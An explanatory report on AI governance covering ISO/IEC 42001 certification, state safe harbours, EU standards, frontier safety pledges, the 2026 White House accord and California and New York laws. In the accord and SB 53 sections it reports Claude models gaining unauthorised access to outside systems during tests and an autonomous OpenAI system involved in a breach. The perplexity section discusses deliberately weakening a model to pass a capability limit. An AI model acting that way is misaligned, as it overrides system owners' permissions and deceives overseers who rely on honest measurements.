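In July 2025, ISO and the IEC published a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the companies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and is meant to ensure that certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that work with AI (ISO, 2025). Its topics include audit time, the form of the certificate, and suspension and withdrawal (iTeh Standards, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use it to judge certifiers.

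These rules came out 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. AWS obtained its certificate before they existed, so its original auditors worked under the general rules.

Rules on audit time address one problem from the Gujarat trial, where audits were so cheap that auditors had no time to do the work. If every certifier must spend a reasonable number of days on an audit, none can win customers by offering a rushed one. But the certified company still chooses and pays its certifier, as it does for ISO 14001.

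Organisations may also have few approved certifiers to choose from. According to Lagonsin's *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026), the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four for ISO/IEC 42001 by September 2026. Other countries have their own accreditation bodies, and a certifier can hold approvals from several. BSI (2026) announced in March that it was the first to hold American, British and Dutch accreditation for the standard.

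### Who holds a certificate, and why

ISO's annual survey first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, so there is no earlier official figure to measure growth from. The same survey counted 739,390 ISO 14001 certificates at the end of 2025.

Unofficial estimates for ISO/IEC 42001 are far lower. The consulting firm BCG (2026) said in January that it had been among the first 100 organisations in the world to be certified. In April, BSI (2026) wrote that only a small number of organisations had been certified. The training company NovelVista repeated an industry estimate of about 350 by mid-2026, but the source of that figure is unclear. The real number could be much higher, because an estimate based on company announcements would miss firms that never publicised their certificates. Many of those firms could be in China, which holds more than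 half of all ISO 14001 certificates.

AI CERTs names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic is the clearest example among them of a specialist frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Microsoft first announced certification in 2025, for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. A buyer would need to check what each certificate covers before comparing these companies, since one may cover a single product and another a whole organisation's AI work.

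Companies seek certification mainly to stand out from competitors, according to Deloitte analysts cited by AI CERTs. AI CERTs adds that cloud customers now ask new suppliers for proof of certification. It has an interest in describing strong demand, but its account fits the history of ISO 14001, which spread when large carmakers demanded it from their suppliers.

Roberts and Ziosi argue that AI may not follow the carmakers' example. A few carmakers bought most of what their suppliers produced, but businesses in every industry buy access to the same AI models, and few are important enough to the developer to dictate terms. Their interviewees said that most international AI standards had few users, but described ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception. They also said that companies felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents from standards bodies, industry groups and governments.

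Certificates and clean audits do not show that a company's AI became safer. Comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones would be difficult because, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, no public dataset records who has adopted which standards. The closest evidence is the mixed research on ISO 14001.

### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

Legislatures can give companies a reason to follow a voluntary framework through a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it follows a named standard. Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the first comprehensive AI law for private companies in the United States, according to Faveri and colleagues. It required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. As passed, the act gave a company a defence if it discovered and fixed the violation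 through user feedback, testing or an internal review, and otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

Colorado then postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and in late 2025 a task force was still working on changes. In those years, companies deciding whether to adopt a framework could not be sure what protection it would give them.

Texas's AI act, which took effect in January 2026, offers a narrower protection. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. This protection may seldom matter, because the act's main prohibitions cover deliberate misuse, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully. A company whose software discriminates by accident is unlikely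 to be liable under the act anyway.

Safe harbours tend to attract companies that are already close to compliance. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a violation that would cost it $500,000, so full protection would save it an average of $25,000 a year. If the company already does most of what the framework recommends and can do the rest for $10,000 a year, adoption is worthwhile. A careless company that would have to spend $100,000 a year is better off taking the risk. The safe harbour would then produce formal adoption but little uptake, unless penalties were larger or violations were more likely to be detected.

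Neither state requires an outside audit before a company can rely on its safe harbour. Each state's attorney general enforces its act and would have reason to test a company's claim only in a dispute. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could then help the company prove its case, if the certificate's scope included the product in question.

Both acts also refer to the latest version of NIST's document, so NIST can change the conditions for protection by revising it, without a vote in either state. The UAE's mandate gave AAOIFI similar influence. But NIST is a federal agency, and its guidance can change with the administration. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

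New York City regulates hiring software more directly. Faveri and colleagues describe a 2021 city law that bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. For the company in the earlier example, the audit would examine the ranking program itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might not cover.

### Government purchasing

Governments can also make a standard a condition of their contracts. The software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, spread this way. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that an American executive order and later purchasing rules made it a practical requirement for suppliers, without any treaty.

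Government purchasing could partly make up for the lack of dominant private buyers that Roberts and Ziosi describe. A government that buys AI for hospitals, schools and tax offices is a large customer even for a major developer. It can also avoid the problem of narrowly scoped certificates by requiring that the certificate cover the product it is buying.

American states have begun to use this power. Most of the state AI laws that Faveri and colleagues describe concern the public sector, and many include purchasing requirements. As of January 2025, governors in about 13 states had also issued orders on how their own governments should use AI. These orders defined AI inconsistently, so a supplier could face different demands from neighbouring states.

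### Why the EU wants its own standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is compulsory, but it relies on voluntary standards to explain what companies must do. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants. The maker must show that each such system meets requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

The Act states these requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the details. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's official journal, a maker that follows it receives a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. A maker can ignore the standard but must then show compliance another way. Roberts and Ziosi expect most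 companies to follow the European standards because doing so is easier, which would make them compulsory in practice.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring this benefit. DQS, which has a commercial interest in the standard, says it "does not by itself confer compliance" with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose which products to include and how much risk to accept. The Act covers every high-risk system the company sells in the EU and requires the company to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever its tolerance for risk. A certificate could still help with compliance, because the standard and the Act require some of the same records and procedures.

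CEN and CENELEC have confirmed that they will adopt some ISO/IEC texts directly as European standards, but a 2024 assessment cited by Roberts and Ziosi found others inadequate for the EU AI Act. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a committee that is matching the international texts to the clauses of EU law.

The European standards have taken longer than planned. The Commission wanted them by April 2025, but the draft on quality management, the European standard closest to ISO/IEC 42001, went out for public comment only that October. The EU has since postponed the duties that the standards are meant to explain. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Hiring software falls under the earlier date, which is 16 months later than first planned.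 The delay gives the drafters more time, but it also gives companies less reason to prepare now.

Even finished standards will not always lead to an outside check. Under the Act as adopted, the maker of a hiring program assesses its own compliance and can cite a European standard as support. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that the wide discretion the Act gives AI companies and industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate code of practice.

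### What standards bodies can do for advanced AI

Roberts and Ziosi of the University of Oxford argue that bodies such as ISO should not try to standardise the newest AI techniques. Like Marchant, they distinguish standards that make products work together, such as a common railway gauge, from standards that protect other people from harm. Most international standards for safe or ethical AI are protective, and companies usually adopt protective standards only under pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion.

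This difference may also explain who helps write them. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from ISO's work, since their products do not need common standards to function. Some older technology companies were very active. ISO gives each country one vote, but a multinational can influence several votes by placing its experts on several national committees.

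ISO standards are also slow to write, taking 18, 24 or 36 months. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a standard that takes 24 months arrives six models later. A 2024 ISO/IEC document on unwanted bias does not focus on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, although ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022. ISO has faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi consider them still too slow for AI. These procedures also involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to get the text they want.

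Wider participation could make standards fairer but even slower to develop. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries have little influence. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Others said that new members reopened questions the committee had nearly settled.

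Roberts and Ziosi therefore propose a division of labour. ISO would handle what they call "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, such as how a company should organise its risk management. Newer organisations would write detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" problems. These organisations include government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces AI benchmarks. For example, an ISO standard could require a company to test its models, and an MLCommons benchmark could supply the test. MLCommons already has a formal link to the ISO/IEC committee, while the safety institutes' links seem weak.

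The study examined only bias in language models, which the researchers do not claim represents all of advanced AI. Many people who write standards have an interest in their own organisation doing the work, so the researchers also interviewed users of standards and people at rival organisations.

The proposal suits ISO/IEC 42001, whose requirements on roles and records need not change with every new model. But it leaves the most important safety questions to the detailed specifications, some of which industry groups would write. Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that without outside pressure, companies have little reason to develop strict rules against harm to others. If the specifications set weak tests, a company could follow the management standard closely and its testing would still be weak.

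### The case for machine-readable standards

Wasi and colleagues want international standards to cover the behaviour of AI products as well as the organisations behind them. They point out that ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard, governs how a company works, while the same AI model may respond differently to new data or unfamiliar requests. They propose that every AI system carry a file, in a standard machine-readable format, that reports on bias, energy use and the origin of the training data. Each version of the format would be numbered so that it could change without causing confusion.

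This would help with the problem of thresholds. The file for the hiring program could report that women's shortlisting rate was 70% of men's, without classing that as acceptable or unacceptable. An American employer could compare it with the 80% rule, and a British employer could apply British law. Countries would need to agree on how to measure bias but not on how much to allow. The file would also describe a particular product, so a buyer would not have to work out whether a company-wide certificate covered it.

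Developers could still choose flattering measures. The proposal requires one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups, but lets developers choose which ones to use. Suppose the company's data label 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women as qualified, and the program shortlists exactly those people. The program treats men and women equally by a measure that compares only qualified applicants, but it fails the 80% rule. If the labels reflect past discrimination, the first measure hides it. Wasi and colleagues would have developers explain their choice and its limitations, but a computer cannot easily judge whether an explanation is honest.

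A measurement taken in one setting may also be a poor guide to how a system will behave elsewhere. Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending business. The business lost money at first, but an improved version of the system did much better in Anthropic's offices in 2025. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Later models may be more reliable, but a file that reported only the results from Anthropic's offices would have misled the newspaper.

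Both precedents that Wasi and colleagues cite depended on more than a good format. They argue that ISO/IEC 27001 helped companies put the EU's data protection law into practice, but those companies also risked large fines for breaking it. The software bill of materials spread after the American government began to require it. The proposed AI file would probably need similar backing. Someone other than the developer would also have to repeat the tests to catch false figures, because software that reads the file would accept them.

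## Safety pledges by frontier AI companies

Frontier AI developers have promised governments more than ISO/IEC 42001 requires. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to publish the results and, in extreme cases, to stop development. They made these promises at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and added new ones in September and December 2026. None of the four pledges carries a penalty. Researchers found public evidence for about half of what companies had promised the White House, and by November 2025 only 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published the promised safety framework. California has since turned some of the promises into legal duties, and a similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027.

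| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Outside checking | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | Test models, protect them from theft, report on their abilities and limits | None | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 20 | Publish a safety framework, set limits on risk, stop if a model exceeds them | No monitoring body | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an internal safety team, an external auditor, a board committee | An auditor that each company hires | None announced |
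| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Several contributors; reports differ on whether they signed | Ten general values, such as human control | None announced | None announced |

### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

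- have people inside and outside the company probe models for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy;
- reward outsiders who find security flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
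- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The original pledge covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to a company's new model if that model only matched OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version closed this gap for companies behind the frontier by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

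Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, taking the wording from the pledge. The promise on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company had security practices for the weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

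The average score was 53%, or about 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight promises, so most of the pledge was achievable. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, earned 8 points in total, out of the 48 available across all 16 companies.

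The low score for security does not prove that security was poor. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences in public, and only the promise on reporting required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also build products mainly on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. The study's firmest finding is that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept much of the pledge, because the White House had created no way to monitor it.

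The high scores do not establish uptake either. The six best scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and early signatories tended to do better than later ones. These companies had invested more in safety research from the start and might have done much of the same work without a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each promise, partly to show whether the pledge changed anything.

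A company can also keep its pledge and achieve little. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested openly available watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. Meta's audio watermark was detectable in all five original clips, but in only one of ten copies altered by changing the playback speed or adding noise. Image and video watermarks survived 19 of 20 similar changes. The test was small, but it shows how a company could mark its audio as promised and still leave listeners unable to recognise most altered copies as AI-generated. No agreed standard defines how much editing a watermark should survive.

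The White House pledge did not cover text, and for years OpenAI withheld a text watermark it had developed. The text watermark it deployed in 2026 is limited to the EU or to users who opt in, according to Nemecek and colleagues. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, so the law is a more likely reason for the deployment than the pledge.

### A safety framework from every company

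The Seoul pledge was easier to check because each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, which explains how it will identify and control severe risks from its models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a company must assess risks throughout a model's life, define in advance the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and explain what it will do if a model reaches that level. If it cannot bring the risk back below that level, it must not develop or deploy the model.

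The 20 signatories included most of the leading Western developers and three Chinese ones, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Nine months later, eight of the 20, including all three Chinese companies, still had not done so. So at most 12 met the deadline, and one of those, Elon Musk's xAI, had only a draft at the time.

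Even the figure of 12 overstates what the pledge achieved. The commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. At most nine companies, fewer than half of the signatories, wrote their first framework after signing, and some of them may have done so partly because they expected legislation. Still, because the pledge required a specific document by a deadline, outsiders could name the companies that had failed to deliver, which was rarely possible with the vaguer White House promises.

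Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, have since proposed that the UN use the Seoul commitments as part of a common safety baseline. Their article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), also calls for independent tests before release, which would provide some of the checking that the Seoul pledge lacks.

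### What the frameworks commit companies to

A published framework may promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and recorded reasons and supporting quotations for each score.

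Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
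| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

Governance had the largest gap, probably because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. Appointing a senior risk officer requires no new science, but the median score for having one was zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit. Measuring the danger of a new model is harder, and even the best practices for doing so scored only 39%.

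Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives a novice a 10% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task, while another promises to delay any model whose risk is "severe". If each company builds a model that raises that chance to 15%, the first has to delay or openly break its promise, while the second can decide that 15% is not severe.

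Several frameworks also had companies judge risk by comparison with competitors. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, others can treat similar safeguards as acceptable, and each later release can lower the standard further without any company technically breaking a promise.

These scores depend on a demanding benchmark, which one of the study's authors helped design. AI risk management is also much younger than aviation safety, so low scores are partly to be expected. OpenAI's 83% on the White House pledge and Anthropic's 34% here are not comparable, because Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had fulfilled a loosely worded pledge, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether the frameworks would meet the standards of a mature industry. Both studies scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

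### Publishing a framework and following it

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how practice can lag behind a published policy. Google already had a safety framework when it released the model in March 2025, but it published the model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told *Time* that it was meeting the commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

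Google may well have done the tests on time, but people were using the model while nobody outside the company could read the results. Because Google distinguished between experimental and general releases, it could decide when its promise to report applied.

A company can also change its framework, and Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. In February 2026 Anthropic, the highest scorer in their study, dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, since a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead, but every other signatory could make the same argument. The Seoul promise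 not to develop or deploy a model with uncontrolled risks also included no exception for what competitors do.

Employees are often the first to know when a company's safety practices fall short. OpenAI ignored concerns about model security that employees raised months before a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to a *New York Times* report described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The breach involved an OpenAI system acting autonomously. Reviewers of public documents could not have found the problem in advance, because the evidence was in company emails.

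### The White House accord of 2026

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents that led to a new American pledge. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems after reaching the internet during tests, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement with President Donald Trump, called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledge, did not sign this one.

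Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
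- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord allows that governments may eventually write its measures into law, but creates no legal duty itself. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

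The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, considers this approach in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, by contrast, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

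The accord set no dates. A White House task force supplied them in December after a meeting with the companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
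| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is complying |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledge, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits. Companies also have to hire auditors a month before they need any internal standards for the auditors to check. Each company writes those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls work as designed.

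Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that led to many false reports in Gujarat. The accord has no announced version of the remedies tested there, such as assigning auditors at random and rechecking their work. Auditing AI is also harder than measuring smoke, because researchers still disagree about how to test a model for some dangers.

The government could still put pressure on companies that fall behind. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead its AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). When the task force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity,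 biological risks and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027, two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. Nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

Researchers will be able to test whether the accord affects companies' safety frameworks, because Stelling and colleagues recorded how little most of them said about audits and risk officers in 2025. The accord would be a plausible cause if the six signatories strengthen their frameworks in these areas and Microsoft and Amazon do not, but something else is probably responsible if all eight improve equally.

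### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks with participants and published them on 4 December.

*King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to remain in control. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that power over AI should be accountable, developers should be cautious at the frontier, and people should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly. Other principles concern the environment, work and education.

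It is not clear that any company has formally adopted the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, one of the organisers, says only that people from these companies and Amazon contributed (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). According to the foundation, the principles offer values against which people can judge their choices and do not prescribe a system of regulation.

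It would be hard to show that a company had broken these principles. Outsiders can look for the document that the Seoul pledge requires, but nobody can say when a company should have become "honest by design" or what evidence would show that it had. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said that engineers now had to put them into practice, with clear responsibility for each stage of a system's life and continued testing.

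The principles may matter more as a basis for later agreements. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to approve a global agreement on AI at that year's summit in Manchester. Companies that have publicly welcomed human control as a value may find it awkward to oppose a specific rule that protects it.

### Legal duties in California and New York

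California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and that train models with a very large amount of computing power. The law turns several of the voluntary promises into duties for them:

- The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is now compulsory, and the company must follow what it has written.
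- A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with its reasons.
- When it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The White House pledge contained a similar promise.
- It must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

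The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns just over $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Publicity and the cost of a court case may worry companies more than the fine.

SB 53 addresses two of the weaknesses in the voluntary system. Companies can no longer weaken a framework without explaining why, and publishing a report three weeks after a release, as Google did, could break the law. But the law does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as a release, so a company might still argue that an experimental release was exempt.

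However, the law sets no minimum level of safety for a framework. A developer that promises to have outside experts test every new model has probably broken the law if it releases one without those tests, while a developer that promises them only "as appropriate" probably hasn't. The law therefore makes specific promises more credible, but gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

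This kind of ambiguity led to an early dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods, and said it was confident it had complied. If OpenAI's reading is right, the company kept its promise, but outside readers had thought it promised more.

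A class action over the Hugging Face breach also invokes California's SB 53. According to Duball, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a state law against computer fraud, and cite SB 53 to argue that the system's autonomy is no defence. Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. Both known attempts to use the law came from private groups, so they show that critics can invoke it but not yet how strictly the state will enforce it.

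New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California usually requires. The agreed fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. New York cannot yet enforce the act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

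Both laws could also lose force if Congress overrides state AI rules, as some members have tried to do. The federal government would then rely mainly on the accord.

### A limit that depends on a measurement

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

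Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each piece before seeing it. These probabilities, multiplied together, give the probability of the whole passage, and then:

perplexity = (1 ÷ probability of the passage)^(1 ÷ number of pieces)

Suppose a passage has four pieces and the model gives each a probability of 1/4. The whole passage then has a probability of 1/256 and a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Better predictions give a lower perplexity, and perfect predictions give a perplexity of 1.

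Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model can calculate. Companies would first have to agree on how to calculate it, because the result depends on how a model divides up text. Suppose one model splits a passage into four pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into eight pieces and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole passage a probability of 1/256, so they predict it equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Measuring per character instead of per piece would remove this problem.

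Anthropic's Kaplan raised deeper objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

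A company near the limit would also want its model to look worse than it is. It could, for example, submit a version trained to predict the test passages badly. An outside tester with full access might detect this, but would find it harder to object to a company that had shifted its effort into reinforcement learning without deceiving anyone. That company would comply with the rule while defeating its purpose, as banks could under the first Basel accord.

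Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on better measures. Combining perplexity with tests of specific abilities, such as hacking or running long projects, would be harder to game than any one number. It would also give companies more to argue about, because they would have to agree on the tests and how to weight them.

### The legal risk of agreeing together

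Any joint limit also has to comply with competition law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the leaders of several competitors supported the idea. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

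American law generally forbids agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce. Customers could argue that a joint slowdown leaves them paying the same subscription for a worse product than competition would have given them. But they would have to prove that the companies had an agreement, and several executives publicly expressing the same opinion is weak evidence of one. A written pledge to hold back models above a certain level would be much stronger evidence.

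A slowdown is riskier for companies than most of the promises they have made so far. An agreement to hire auditors or publish safety reports need not reduce what a company sells. The Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model could, but each company sets its own threshold and decides when to stop. A common perplexity limit would take those decisions away from individual companies, making it both riskier for them and more effective.

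Competition law can also weaken enforcement within an industry. It was one reason the American chemical association hesitated to punish members that neglected Responsible Care. AI developers that jointly refused to deal with a company for breaking a safety pledge could also face a complaint under competition law.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from a business group opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Under the September accord, signed 11 days after the lawsuit, the companies meet regularly to set standards, and the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that oversees the accord. Because the FTC enforces competition law,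 his involvement may reassure the companies about the government's intentions, but it does not prevent customers from suing.

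## The G7 and EU codes for advanced AI

No official body monitors whether companies keep their Seoul pledges. Two other voluntary codes address many of the same companies. The G7's Hiroshima code, published in 2023, relies on companies to publish their own answers to a questionnaire. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how to meet existing legal duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. By 6 December, the Commission had questioned more than 30 providers but had not announced any formal investigation.

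| | Hiroshima code | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2023 | July 2025 |
| Companies it addresses | Developers of "the most advanced AI systems" | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models |
| What a company hands over | Public answers to a questionnaire | Documents and safety reports, many of them only for the regulator |
| Who can demand more | Nobody | The Commission's AI Office |
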